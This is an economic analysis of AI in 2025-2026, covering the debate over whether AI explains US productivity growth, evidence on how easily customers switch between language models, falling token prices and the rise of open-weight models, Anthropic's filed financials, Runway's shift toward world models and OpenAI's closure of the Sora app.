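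Brynjolfsson, the best-known optimist, argued in February 2026 that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve, as Ma (2026) reported in Fortune. Syverson, who helped develop the same theory, is more cautious. Growth picked up in mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out and while spending on AI was still small, so Syverson thinks AI is unlikely to have been the only cause at the start, though it could have contributed more later. Syverson also found that productivity growth tended to speed up more in sectors that used more AI, but the relationship was weak enough to be chance. Leaving out retail, which sped up a lot while using little AI, more than doubles the correlation, though Syverson admits that dropping an inconvenient sector is "living dangerously".

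In CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Philip Luck argues against crediting AI with the growth in US productivity. Luck thinks firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, then met later demand without hiring many more. A shop with ten workers and enough business for eight can raise its output per worker by 25% when customers return, with no new technology. Luck tested this explanation against six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, one of them built from about two million conversations with Claude. None predicted which industries cut hours after 2022 or which had faster productivity growth. The number of surplus workers an industry had kept did predict the cuts in hours.

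This is the most direct test of the rival explanations, but its detailed productivity data stop in 2024. Corporate use of AI grew a great deal after that, according to the ChatGPT Enterprise records. Luck accepts that AI may be having large effects inside firms, and that these effects may not yet appear in industry totals.

Luck also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure of productivity that adjusts for equipment and for how intensively firms use it and their workers. This measure grew only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew about 2.5%. A company that buys more servers can raise output per hour without becoming more efficient, and the broader measure removes that effect. A J-curve would depress the broader measure too, so the low growth could mean that AI is doing little, that firms are still investing in reorganisation, or both. The San Francisco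 Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* notes that economists recognised the boom of the 1990s only once it was well under way.

Changes in the mix of workers can also distort productivity figures. According to an Economist analysis published in The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, tighter immigration policy has reduced the number of workers in farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low. When these workers leave, average output per hour rises even if nobody who remains produces more.

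The third quarter of 2026 fits a technology boom somewhat better. Luck's main argument from history is that output growth rose to about 5% a year in the late 1990s, whereas in recent years output had grown at its old pace while growth in hours worked slowed. In the third quarter, output grew at a rate of 4.9% with hours flat. Several more such quarters would seriously weaken Luck's case. But manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the year, so the gains aren't yet appearing in factories, where electricity's measured surge came.

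Forecasts of how much AI will eventually add to annual labour productivity growth differ by a factor of ten. BMO, a Canadian bank, puts most private economists' estimates at 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. Anthropic's researchers estimated 1.8 points in November 2025 and cut this to between 1.0 and 1.2 early in 2026. Productivity growth is 0.8 points higher in this business cycle than in the last, so on most private estimates AI would explain less than half of the increase even if its full effect had already arrived.

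### What happens inside firms that adopt AI

Firms that use AI are more productive than firms that don't, but they may have been more productive before they adopted it. Suppose workers at one firm produced €120,000 each both before and after it bought an AI system, while workers at a firm without AI produced €100,000 each. The first firm is 20% more productive, but AI didn't contribute to the difference.

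Calvino and Fontanelli, in *AI Users Are Not All Alike*, looked for this effect among French firms, separating those that buy AI from those that develop their own. AI users appeared to gain largely because productive, digitally advanced firms were more likely to adopt it. The exception was firms that developed their own AI, whose advantage was not largely due to this selection. They first published the result in 2023, so it mostly concerns older kinds of AI, but the selection continues. Chatterji and colleagues found that American public companies with ChatGPT Enterprise were larger, were more valuable and spent more on research than those without it.

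Randomised trials avoid the problem because chance decides who gets the AI. Imas's *Who Uses AI (and How)?* describes a trial in which researchers gave a random selection of 640 small-business owners in Kenya access to an AI adviser based on GPT-4. On average, it made no difference to their businesses. Owners who had been doing well raised their revenue by more than 15%, while those who had been doing badly lost about 8%. The second group got advice that was no worse, but it helped them less because they asked about harder and vaguer problems.

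Studies of well-defined tasks have found more consistent gains. Baily and colleagues cite one in which call-centre workers with an AI assistant became 14% more productive and another in which programmers finished a task almost 56% faster. Someone else had already chosen a suitable task in those studies, but a business owner has to find one, which is part of the complementary innovation that a general-purpose technology requires.

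Adopting AI can also damage what a firm already does well. Research in an American Economic Association conference programme found J-curves within individual establishments, with losses at older ones. About a third of those losses came from abandoning structured ways of managing production. This supports the J-curve but also shows that some of the early dip is a real loss that better accounting wouldn't remove.

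### Could AI pay off more slowly, or faster, than electricity?

Timothy Bresnahan, who helped define general-purpose technologies in the 1990s, wrote a 2024 paper on which paths of innovation would make AI one. In Castellacci's summary, he argues that the bottleneck is what users invent, not the AI itself. Early machine learning spread mainly among companies such as Amazon and Google, which had been digital from the start and could use it to replace older software or do entirely new tasks without reorganising much. A bank with decades of separate departments and records has more to change. On this view, repeating the easy applications won't be enough to make AI general-purpose, because firms outside the technology industry must find new ways to use it.

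The figures for 2026 fit this concern fairly well. AI use was highest in information, finance and professional services, and most users had applied it to only a few functions. KPMG's migration assistant is the kind of invention Bresnahan is looking for, but he and two colleagues later found that the really novel ones are rare, though they are the most valuable.

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that AI is a general-purpose technology (GPT) and concludes that its benefits will come slowly. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, published on Overcoming Bias, he argues that steam, electricity and personal computers all took decades to deliver their benefits because users had to reorganise and build new equipment. Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, during an earlier boom, and admits he believed the hype. He proposes judging AI by whether it noticeably changes economic growth or the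 share of people in work.

Hanson quotes a reply from Andrew McAfee, who studies technology and business at MIT. McAfee expects generative AI to have its effects sooner because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. So far it has spread quickly, as McAfee predicted, but its effects have been slow to appear, at least in the national figures, as Hanson expected. Hanson's forecast deliberately ignores the details of the technology, which protects it from hype but also means that no improvement in AI could change it.

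The comparison with electricity may understate AI, because AI could do much of the reorganising that made earlier technologies slow. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI agent can write software, map a company's procedures and help plan new ones. A commenter on Hanson's post raised this possibility but thought it was a long way off. AI tools already do some of this work. Barr says that in one recent Federal Reserve project to update hundreds of databases, they halved the time needed and found and fixed 30% more problems in testing than in earlier migrations.

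Other causes of the delay may also be weaker this time. Factory owners had to wait for old buildings to wear out and for enough engineers to learn the new designs. An insurance office has less to rebuild, and every copy of a model has the same skills. But an AI can't give itself access to a company's records, decide which department loses its budget or persuade a regulator to accept a new procedure. New companies avoid some of these obstacles, so the gains may come from them replacing old ones. Barr describes a scenario like this, in which start-ups built around AI displace the firms that can't adapt and many people lose their jobs, but thinks the evidence so far looks more like the ordinary early stage of a general-purpose technology.

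### What a general-purpose technology earns for its makers

If AI becomes a general-purpose technology, its benefits will be large and mostly in other industries, but each firm's share will depend on what its competitors can copy. Medical devices offer an early example because American regulators must clear each one, so there is a record of which firms brought AI to market and when. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (Shermatov, Robin and Geuna, 2026) linked these clearances to patents and company accounts. Firms that introduced AI devices had higher output per worker, and the gain grew with each further device. Their profit margins rose less, and in some versions of the analysis not at all. Shermatov and colleagues think that competitors with similar devices were pushing prices down.

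KPMG's position is better because its competitors can buy the same assistant from SAP but not KPMG's archive. Using AI for research may favour users in the same way. A drug company that discovers a medicine with a rented model can patent the medicine, while the model's maker is paid for the tokens. An AI laboratory profits more directly if it uses its model to improve its own methods and keeps the results to itself.

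National figures can't show which of these companies is winning. Workers received 52.7% of American business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. A larger share therefore went to business owners, but the figure combines model makers with every other kind of business, and causes other than AI may explain the change.

Suppliers also risk building too early. If their customers take ten years to reorganise, data centres built for the eventual demand may stand partly idle while their chips age. Barr compares this to the overbuilding of railways and fibre-optic networks.

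## Can customers swap one model for another?

Sales records are a better guide than national figures to which companies can make money from AI. Valenzuela claims that models are commodities, and Narayanan and Kapur warn that selling access to models will never pay for the data centres. Both arguments depend on whether customers switch when a cheaper model can do the same job. If they do, model makers have to compete on price, whereas a maker whose customers stay can charge well above its costs.

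*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied this with data from two marketplaces. One is OpenRouter, which lets software developers connect a program once and then send requests to hundreds of models, at the sellers' usual prices plus a fee of about 5%. The economists collected its published prices from July 2023 onwards and its daily usage figures for 2025. The other is Microsoft's cloud service Azure, whose records show which models each customer firm used between July 2023 and June 2025.

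Neither source covers people who use ChatGPT or Claude through the makers' own apps, or firms that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies building apps, and programming accounted for nearly half of their recent use. They chose a service that exists to make switching easy, so they probably switch more than most buyers. Azure's customers are likely more established, but Azure did not offer Anthropic's or Google's models during the study. Two of the four economists worked at Microsoft and one at Amazon.

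### Falling prices and frequent changes of leader

To compare prices fairly, Demirer and colleagues tracked the cheapest model at each score on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, which combines eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and other skills. The price of matching GPT-4, the best model of 2023, fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, so a customer still happy with that quality could have paid about $1 in 2025 for work that cost $1,000 in 2023.

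Open-weight models were also far cheaper than closed ones with the same score. The economists estimated how a model's price varied with its score, its age, its maker and whether its weights were open. In their estimates,

open-weight price ÷ closed price ≈ e^(−2) ≈ 0.135

so an open-weight model cost about 13 or 14 cents where an equally capable closed one cost a dollar. They put the discount at 87 to 90%. One reason is competition among the companies that host open-weight models and sell access to them. By late 2025, 14 of these models had at least ten hosts each, while most closed models had a single seller.

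Market shares on OpenRouter changed quickly too. Anthropic had half of all tokens at its peak in early 2025, Google had just over 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI took a large share after it released Grok Code Fast 1 in late August. The ten most-used models of December 2025 had about 60% of the tokens, and their makers had not yet released any of them that February. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, is a shorter version of their study for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* and also reports the falling prices, the discount and the turnover.

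The turnover is weaker evidence for Valenzuela than the prices are. People don't switch electricity suppliers to get better electricity. Customers who rush to each new model evidently care which one they use, which fits the argument that research keeps producing something worth paying for.

### Customers who stayed with expensive models

Most buyers kept using closed models, although they would have moved to open-weight ones if they had treated models with equal scores as the same. The study's introduction puts the open-weight share of tokens consistently below 30%, but its monthly figures show that the share rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% in December. Even in August, more than half of all tokens came from closed models.

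The average price customers paid per token also barely fell in 2025. It stayed near $1 per million tokens of input (the text a customer sends) and moved between about $2 and $4 for output. Customers used the savings to buy better models, and the median model score, weighted by use, rose from 0.30 in January to 0.44 by the end of the year. *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, by asator, quotes the journal version as describing firms "upgrading to more capable models as prices fall". A maker can therefore hold its price if it keeps improving its model, but otherwise it loses customers or has to cut the price. Makers of closed models rarely cut prices. Weighted by use, only 0.9% of closed-model prices changed in a given week, compared with 10.5% of open-weight prices.

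On Azure, just over half of firms used a single model in a given month in mid-2025, down from more than three-quarters two years earlier. Most firms that used several models relied on one for over 90% of their use. Demirer and colleagues conclude that these firms were trying out a second model rather than dividing their work between two. But the Azure data probably overstate how many firms rely on one model, because they leave out use on other clouds. A firm that did half its work with an OpenAI model on Azure and half with Claude on Amazon's cloud would look like a single-model customer.

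MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* finds that new models rarely draw their users from rival makers. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the older Claude 3.5 fell by nearly as many tokens as the new model gained, while use of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Grok Code Fast 1 won a huge share within a week, partly because one popular coding app offered it free, but the other leading models kept growing as before. The comparison covers only about 20 days on either side of each release, so it would miss a firm that switched after three months of testing.

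### Why pay ten times more for the same score?

A benchmark score is an average over test questions, and a customer has a particular job to do. Suppose a software company can run a coding agent on a closed model for $3 a task or on an open-weight model for 30 cents. Both have the same score, but on this company's code the closed model fails 5% of the time and the open-weight one 10%. (All these figures are invented.) If an engineer has to spend $80 worth of time fixing each failure, the average cost per task is $3 + $4 = $7 with the closed model and $0.30 + $8 = $8.30 with the open-weight one. The expensive model is cheaper to use. In symbols, it is worth its price when

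(f₁ − f₂) × L > p₂ − p₁

where f₁ and p₁ are the cheap model's failure rate and price, f₂ and p₂ are the expensive model's, and L is the cost of a failure. Here the closed model pays off whenever a failure costs more than $54. For a shop that translates product descriptions and loses $2 on a bad one, the same failure rates would make the open-weight model much cheaper, at 50 cents against $3.10.

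The prices OpenRouter's customers paid varied in roughly this way. On average, programmers used the most capable models and translators used the least capable. Customers paid $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation, where the text is meant to make a website rank higher, and 17 cents for translation. Legal work doesn't fit the pattern, because customers paid only 16 cents for it even though mistakes can be expensive.

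Demirer and colleagues also suggest that buyers distrust open-weight models because of privacy concerns, weaker brands or poorer customer support. Hosts differ in speed and reliability, and a slow answer can be useless in a live product. Some customers have little to gain from switching. A firm that spends $2,000 a year on tokens could save $1,800 by moving to a model at a tenth of the price, but testing it could easily cost more than that in engineers' time.

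### What a 10% price cut does to revenue

Demirer and colleagues also estimated how strongly sales respond to price, which economists call the price elasticity of demand. They compared companies that host the same open-weight model, so that differences between models could not affect the result. They found an elasticity of 1.11, which means a 1% price cut raises sales by about 1.1%.

Suppose a host sells 1,000 batches of a million tokens a day at $1 each and cuts its price to 90 cents. With an elasticity of 1.11, its daily sales rise to

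1,000 × 0.9^(−1.11) ≈ 1,124 batches

and its revenue goes from $1,000 to about $1,012. The 10% price cut brings in 1.2% more revenue. If each batch costs 60 cents to produce, the host's profit falls from $400 to $337. Even the small gain in revenue is uncertain, because the estimate has a standard error of 0.22 and the true elasticity could well be below 1.

An elasticity of 1.11 is surprisingly low for hosts selling the same model. Under Bertrand competition, the cheaper host would take nearly every customer. If the estimate also held in the long run, a host would earn the most by charging about ten times its costs (the standard formula is price = c × ε/(ε − 1), where c is cost and ε is elasticity). Such a markup is hard to believe with up to 20 rivals selling the same model. The estimate comes from day-to-day price changes, and a developer may take weeks to notice a cheaper host. OpenRouter's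 software also chooses the host for many requests, based on more than price.

The result is therefore better evidence about a seller's next few days than about its long-run pricing power. It doesn't show whether a customer would swap Claude for DeepSeek, because the economists never compared two models. It also overstates how much the whole market would respond to lower prices, because a host that cuts its price alone takes some customers from other hosts, which it can't do if they all cut together. For this reason the economists doubted that cheaper tokens would raise total spending in the short run.

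### The move to open-weight models in 2026

The study's figures on open-weight use are now out of date. On OpenRouter, open-weight models rose from 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending. They therefore cost about ten times as much per token on average, similar to the gap Demirer and colleagues found a year earlier. This comparison doesn't adjust for differences in ability.

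Vercel, which hosts web applications and runs a similar gateway to models from many makers, recorded the same shift. The figures for April and June come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), those for July from its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*, and those for August from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

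| Month of 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Closed price per token, relative to open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% | at least 3 times |
| June | 29% | under 4% | about 10 times or more |
| July | 36% | nearly 9% | about 6 times |
| August | 56% | 14% | about 8 times |

heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported that the open-weight share of tokens had passed 70% by October and that customers were becoming more willing to switch.

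Some customers were clearly leaving one maker for another. In July, Google's share of the tokens used by personal assistants on Vercel fell by more than half. Most of the lost share went to DeepSeek, whose own share more than tripled. The 2025 releases had led to little switching of this kind.

The customers who moved seem to have been few and large. In June, when open-weight models accounted for 29% of Vercel's tokens, only about one in eight of its enterprise customers used any, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) reports that most applications with the fewest requests used a single model, while most with at least a million requests used 11 or more. Given the cost of switching, one would expect this pattern, because the heaviest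 users have the most to save.

Shares of tokens also exaggerate how much work moved, because agents use so many tokens per request. An agent sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step. In October, the average request from an agent on OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a person's. Agents accounted for 79% of tokens in November but only 21% of requests. Their operators have strong reasons to look for cheap tokens, and the price they paid per million fell from $1.00 in early January to 12 cents in November. The price for people's requests fell from 82 cents to 41 cents.

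The average price on OpenRouter fell by 84% between January and late November 2026, from 88 to 14 cents per million paid tokens, after hardly moving in 2025. Switching models explains only part of the fall. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) reports OpenRouter's estimates that 28% of the decline came from customers moving to open-weight models, 16% from a larger share of input tokens, which cost less than output tokens, and 33% from caching. With caching, a host stores text that it has already processed and charges much less when an agent sends it again.

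Over the same period, paid tokens grew 52-fold and spending 8.4-fold. That is far more growth than the price response the economists found would predict, partly because agents also became much more capable during the year. People would have used them more even at January's prices. Since early October, spending on OpenRouter has grown more slowly than the number of tokens.

A customer can also cut its use of an expensive model without giving it up. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa+ runs partly on Anthropic's Claude. According to internal Amazon documents reviewed by Business Insider, the assistant's cloud bill was on course for about $1.7 billion in 2026, nearly three times the year before, and the cost per monthly user was about 60% above Amazon's target. Amazon planned to send more requests to its own models, reuse saved answers, and handle simple commands such as turning on a light with ordinary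 software instead of a language model. It expected these changes to let the same computing capacity serve more than four times as many requests. Amazon wanted to buy less from Anthropic even though it is one of Anthropic's largest investors.

OpenRouter and Vercel handle only a small part of the market. In the last full week of November, OpenRouter processed 250 trillion tokens, worth at most $35 million at 14 cents per million. Anthropic alone took in about $1.3 billion a week during the third quarter.

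### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $70 billion in late September 2026, according to people familiar with the company's finances cited in *Scoop*, an Axios report (Mills, 2026). It had grown by more than 70% since the start of July, and revenue from business customers had more than doubled. Axios could not learn how much OpenAI spent to earn this revenue.

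More is known about Anthropic, which on 26 October filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public and added its third-quarter results a week later. In this table, the operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business. The adjusted margin leaves out share-based staff pay and non-cash gifts to charity. The first quarter's revenue and operating loss are the half-year figures minus the second-quarter figures.

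| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | loss of $1.7 billion | −13% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | profit of $974 million | 19% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | loss of $567 million | 11% |

Most of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from customers who paid for the tokens they used, and a smaller part came from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). So far, an AI company can build a very large business on metered use. This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapur, because an AI company can also charge by the token for its own products, and they were describing a later and slower market.

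Anthropic's net loss looks much worse than its operating results. In the first half of 2026, it lost $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Of that loss, $72.4 billion came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If an investor lends a company $1 billion that can be exchanged for $1 billion of shares, and the shares triple in value, the company owes the investor something worth $3 billion. It must then record a $2 billion loss, even though it hasn't paid anyone. Anthropic's loss was so large mainly because investors had come to think the company was worth more. In the same six months, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

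An accounting charge also made up $34 billion of the $42 billion loss for 2025, according to Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. The remaining $8 billion was still well above that year's revenue of nearly $4.6 billion.

Future spending is the larger risk. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, added up seven contracts for computing capacity and equipment worth $630 billion, and found that Anthropic would have to pay 70% of this, about $441 billion, even if it didn't use what it had reserved. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that the amended filing a week later listed total computing commitments of $895.4 billion. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic is relying on years of further growth.

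### How much pricing power the accounts reveal

Fast revenue growth doesn't prove that a company can charge high prices. A company that halves its price per token and sells ten times as many tokens has five times the revenue. Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing is more informative. It rose from about 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. But Anthropic could have achieved this by charging more, running its models more cheaply or using a smaller share of its computing for training.

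Even if the improvement came entirely from lower costs, Anthropic kept much of the saving, which strong price competition would have forced it to pass on to customers. This suggests it had some pricing power, at least while computing capacity was scarce. But scarcity can also hurt a model maker. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought about $5 billion of short-term capacity, so part of what customers paid for Claude went to the owners of the chips. Its costs grew faster than its revenue, and its operating profit became a loss.

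Anthropic's growth also slowed in the third quarter, to about 45% over three months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to the quality of OpenAI's model Astra. OpenAI's business revenue more than doubled over roughly the same period. If Mowshowitz is right, business customers switch between the leading makers of closed models, more because of quality than price. The figures don't confirm that customers switched, because OpenAI may have found new customers or sold more to firms that kept using Claude.

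Some of Anthropic's customers also have strong bargaining power. Its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of its revenue came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell competing models. If one of these companies steered its customers to other models, Anthropic could lose more revenue than if thousands of small developers switched.

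The commitments to pay for unused capacity could further weaken Anthropic's ability to keep its prices up. A company owes this money whether or not it makes a sale, so the commitments don't stop it from cutting prices to win one, just as training costs don't in a price war. Anthropic's profitable quarter came during a capacity shortage, so it is weak evidence of what the company could charge if its competitors had idle computers.

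## Generative video companies that train their own models

Companies that sell video models also have customers who can switch to a competitor, but they have much less revenue than Anthropic, and generating a clip takes far more computing than generating a page of text. In 2026, Runway's annualised revenue roughly doubled, OpenAI closed its video app Sora, and Google, ByteDance and Kuaishou kept improving their video models, which their other businesses could pay for.

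### Runway's start in film tools and open research

Runway's three founders, two from Chile and one from Greece, met at New York University's Tisch School of the Arts, according to *Runway started by helping filmmakers* (Bellan, 2026). Valenzuela, Germanidis and Alejandro Matamala-Ortiz started the company in 2018 with the directory of machine-learning models. Sacra reports that they changed course when they noticed that film-makers mostly used it for tedious jobs such as rotoscoping, which means tracing an actor's outline in every frame so that an editor can replace the background. Sacra also says Runway's tools cut a five-hour rotoscoping job to five minutes.

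Runway was also doing basic research. Patrick Esser, who worked there, was one of five authors of the 2022 paper on latent diffusion, the method behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. The others were academics in Germany. Earlier diffusion models removed noise from every pixel, which was slow. Latent diffusion first compresses the picture, removes the noise from the compressed version, and expands the result at the end. For an image 512 pixels square, the first version of Stable Diffusion worked on

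64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers

instead of 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432, a 48-fold reduction. This made it possible to run a good image generator on a home computer.

Stability AI, a London start-up that paid for the computing, became the company most people associated with Stable Diffusion. When Runway published version 1.5 itself in October 2022, Stability AI asked the hosting site Hugging Face to take it down, but soon withdrew the request. Runway had helped to invent the method and anyone could use it, which fits Valenzuela's later statement that there are no secrets. Runway kept the parameters of its own video models private from 2023.

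Those models brought Runway closer to the film industry. The makers of *Everything Everywhere All at Once* had already used its editing tools, and Runway later signed agreements with AMC Networks and the studio Lionsgate. Sacra's *Runway vs. OpenAI* reports that the Lionsgate deal, signed in September 2024, let Runway train a model on the studio's 20,000 titles. The following month, Valenzuela published his essay calling models commodities. But a model trained on Lionsgate's films would not be a commodity if competitors couldn't match it.

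### Revenue of $200 million, and what it leaves out

Runway raised $308 million in April 2025 at a valuation of just over $3 billion. It was then reportedly aiming for $300 million in annualised revenue by the end of the year (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Sacra estimates that it reached $96 million.

Runway raised another $315 million in February 2026 despite missing the target by two-thirds. The private equity firm General Atlantic led the round. Bloomberg Law's *AI Video Startup Runway Valued at $5.3 Billion With New Funding* (2026) attributes the $5.3 billion valuation to a person familiar with the deal. Sacra calculates that this was about 53 times annualised revenue, which is hard to justify by clip sales that had grown 37% in a year. Runway had released its world model GWM-1 two months earlier, so investors were probably paying for its prospects in world models, a market it had barely entered.

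Revenue then grew much faster. On 8 September 2026 Runway disclosed annualised revenue of more than $200 million, 钛媒体 reported the next day. Three weeks earlier, Runway's chief revenue officer, Holcombe (2026), wrote in *The Next Phase of Enterprise Video Generation* on the company's site that the business had "more than doubled this year". Holcombe gave no dollar figure, but doubling Sacra's $96 million gives $192 million, close to the amount Runway later disclosed.

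Runway's growth was uneven. Sacra estimated $100 million for April 2026, hardly more than in December. On 8 May Germanidis announced that Runway had added over $40 million since the quarter began, with the quarter not yet half over. 钛媒体 calculates that at that pace Runway would have added well over $150 million between April and September. Measured from Sacra's April estimate, it added a little over $100 million, so its daily gain fell by roughly half after early May, unless that estimate is too high.

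Holcombe also reported net revenue retention of over 300%. This compares what last year's customers pay now with what they paid then, counting those who left as paying nothing. If the figure covered every customer, last year's customers alone would have tripled Runway's revenue. By Sacra's estimates, total revenue grew by less than that, even including new customers. The figure therefore probably covers only some customers, most likely large companies. One of them, among the 20 largest in America, increased its use 17-fold.

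Holcombe attributes much of the recent growth to large companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and the insurer Allstate, which use Runway largely for advertising. According to a Runway case study cited by 钛媒体, the financial services company Chime turned photographs of nearly 100 customers into television advertisements and saved $200,000 on a single clip. Holcombe mentions a broadcast commercial that cost a few thousand dollars and would once have cost more than $5 million. The seller chose these examples, but savings a tenth as large would still explain why marketing departments sign up.

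Runway has not published its costs, so its annualised revenue does not show whether it is profitable. It has also not said how much of the $200 million comes from subscriptions, sales to developers and licences, or how much comes from its own models and how much from other companies' models. The split between models matters most here because Runway, like Higgsfield, has to pay the supplier for every clip made with another company's model.

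### How Runway's description of itself changed

In an older description quoted by Contrary Research, Runway's applied research was meant to serve "art, entertainment and human creativity". In October 2024, Valenzuela called Runway a media and entertainment company and rejected the label "AI company". By July 2025, the founders' new plan was to build immersive worlds, according to *Runway’s AI transformed films* (Garfinkle, 2025). CryptoRank reports that at the time of the 2026 funding round, Runway described itself as an applied AI research company that built world models "for universal simulation".

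By autumn 2026, the headline on Runway's home page no longer mentioned film. The page, titled *Building Real-World Intelligence*, gives the company's aim as "foundational Real-World Intelligence that can understand, simulate and act in the world". It lists three platforms built on the same models, for creative work, developers and robotics. From this page alone, a reader would take Runway for an AI laboratory.

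The same page also advertises "the best models from Runway and other labs". Customers can choose among them or leave the choice to a router, software that picks a model for each job according to cost, quality and speed. Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog* shows how much of its catalogue now comes from other companies. In the first 20 days of November 2026, Runway added new models or versions from seven other developers, including ByteDance, Kuaishou, Google and OpenAI. The changelog listed no new Runway model in those weeks, though the company had presented GWM Worlds 2 in September.

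Runway also reaches some customers through its competitors. Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok can use Runway's tools without leaving the chat. Adobe, whose editing software competes with Runway's, gets early access to new Runway models and sells them in its Firefly product. Runway is now a supplier, customer and competitor of several of the same companies.

### Did Runway abandon the 2024 thesis or carry it out?

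Much of what Runway did after 2024 contradicts Valenzuela's essay, in which he declared the foundation built and told people to stop concentrating on better models. In February 2026, 16 months later, the company made Germanidis joint chief executive. Runway's *New Leaders to Support Our Next Phase of Growth* (2026) calls him the driving force behind its research and says that the new title formalised an existing arrangement. Holcombe writes that world models are the fastest path to "real-world superintelligence", a goal that media companies don't usually state. If the next important advances were going to come from people making things with existing models, Runway could have spent its money on films and games.

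But Runway's treatment of clips follows the essay closely. "Models are converging," Holcombe writes, adding that no company that sells only models keeps a lead for long. Holcombe expects companies to compete instead on the product and on how cheaply they can deliver it. Runway offers rival models alongside Gen-4.5, its own clip generator, and lets software choose between them. A company convinced that its model was far better would have little reason to build that software. On this reading, Valenzuela was right that clip generation would become a commodity, and Runway sensibly moved its research to something harder.

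A simple change of mind is unlikely, because Runway was already pursuing world models when Valenzuela wrote that the era of AI companies was over. Germanidis had announced the programme in December 2023. He told JDN in *Anastasis Germanidis (Runway) : "Les modèles de Runway seront extrêmement utiles en robotique"* (2026) that storytelling was still the heart of the company. The two executives seem to have described different parts of the same business, and world models, the part Valenzuela left out, have since moved to the top of the home page.

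The essay's forecast has held up fairly well for clips but badly for AI companies. Runway now accepts that a better model gives no lasting advantage in a product that several companies can make, but it is betting that a better model will give one in a newer product, world models. That bet could fail for the reason Holcombe gives. World models may converge too, since Google's Genie 3 and World Labs' model both came out before Runway's GWM-1.

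Sacra points out that each rival model Runway adds makes its platform more useful but its own models less important. If customers gradually choose Seedance or Kling for most clips, Runway's revenue could keep rising while the case for running its own lab weakens.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI tried a different way to sell clips, releasing Sora 2 in September 2025 with a standalone app. People used the app to make short videos from text, put themselves and their friends in them, and scroll through other people's. It went to the top of Apple's download chart. In December Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license more than 200 characters for Sora. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, and the Disney agreement fell through with it.

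Published estimates of what Sora cost range from about $1 million to $15 million a day. The high one comes from Forbes in November 2025. An analyst at the investment firm Cantor Fitzgerald, Deepak Mathivanan, had estimated that a ten-second clip took about 40 minutes of work by a single chip, spread over several chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $1.30. Forbes assumed that a quarter of the app's 4.5 million users each made ten clips a day:

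4,500,000 × 0.25 × 10 × $1.30 ≈ $14.6 million

The low figure comes from The Wall Street Journal, which reported after the closure that the app had been losing about $1 million a day. It also reported that the number of users had peaked at around a million and then fallen below 500,000.

Most of the gap between the two figures comes from the number of people using Sora, not the cost of a clip. With 500,000 users and everything else unchanged, Forbes's calculation gives about $1.6 million a day. Forbes had counted people who downloaded the new app, and many of them stopped using it. Its assumption of ten clips a day was also a guess, and a high one for people who had come mainly to watch.

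The cost per clip is uncertain too. OpenAI charged developers 10 cents a second for the standard version of Sora 2, or $1 for a ten-second clip, so either it was selling below cost or Mathivanan's estimate was somewhat high. But most people in the app paid nothing, so OpenAI would have lost money even if clips cost much less to make. Bill Peebles, who led Sora, called its economics "completely unsustainable" a month after the launch.

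OpenAI could have afforded a loss of $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. The bigger problem was the shortage of computing capacity that Altman had described at the BlackRock summit less than two weeks before the closure. While a chip was making free clips, it could not write code for paying customers. Anthropic took in $2.08 per dollar of computing in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, the $1.30 of chip time behind one clip might have brought in about $2.70. The rate includes computing used for training, which suggests that chips serving customers earned even more.

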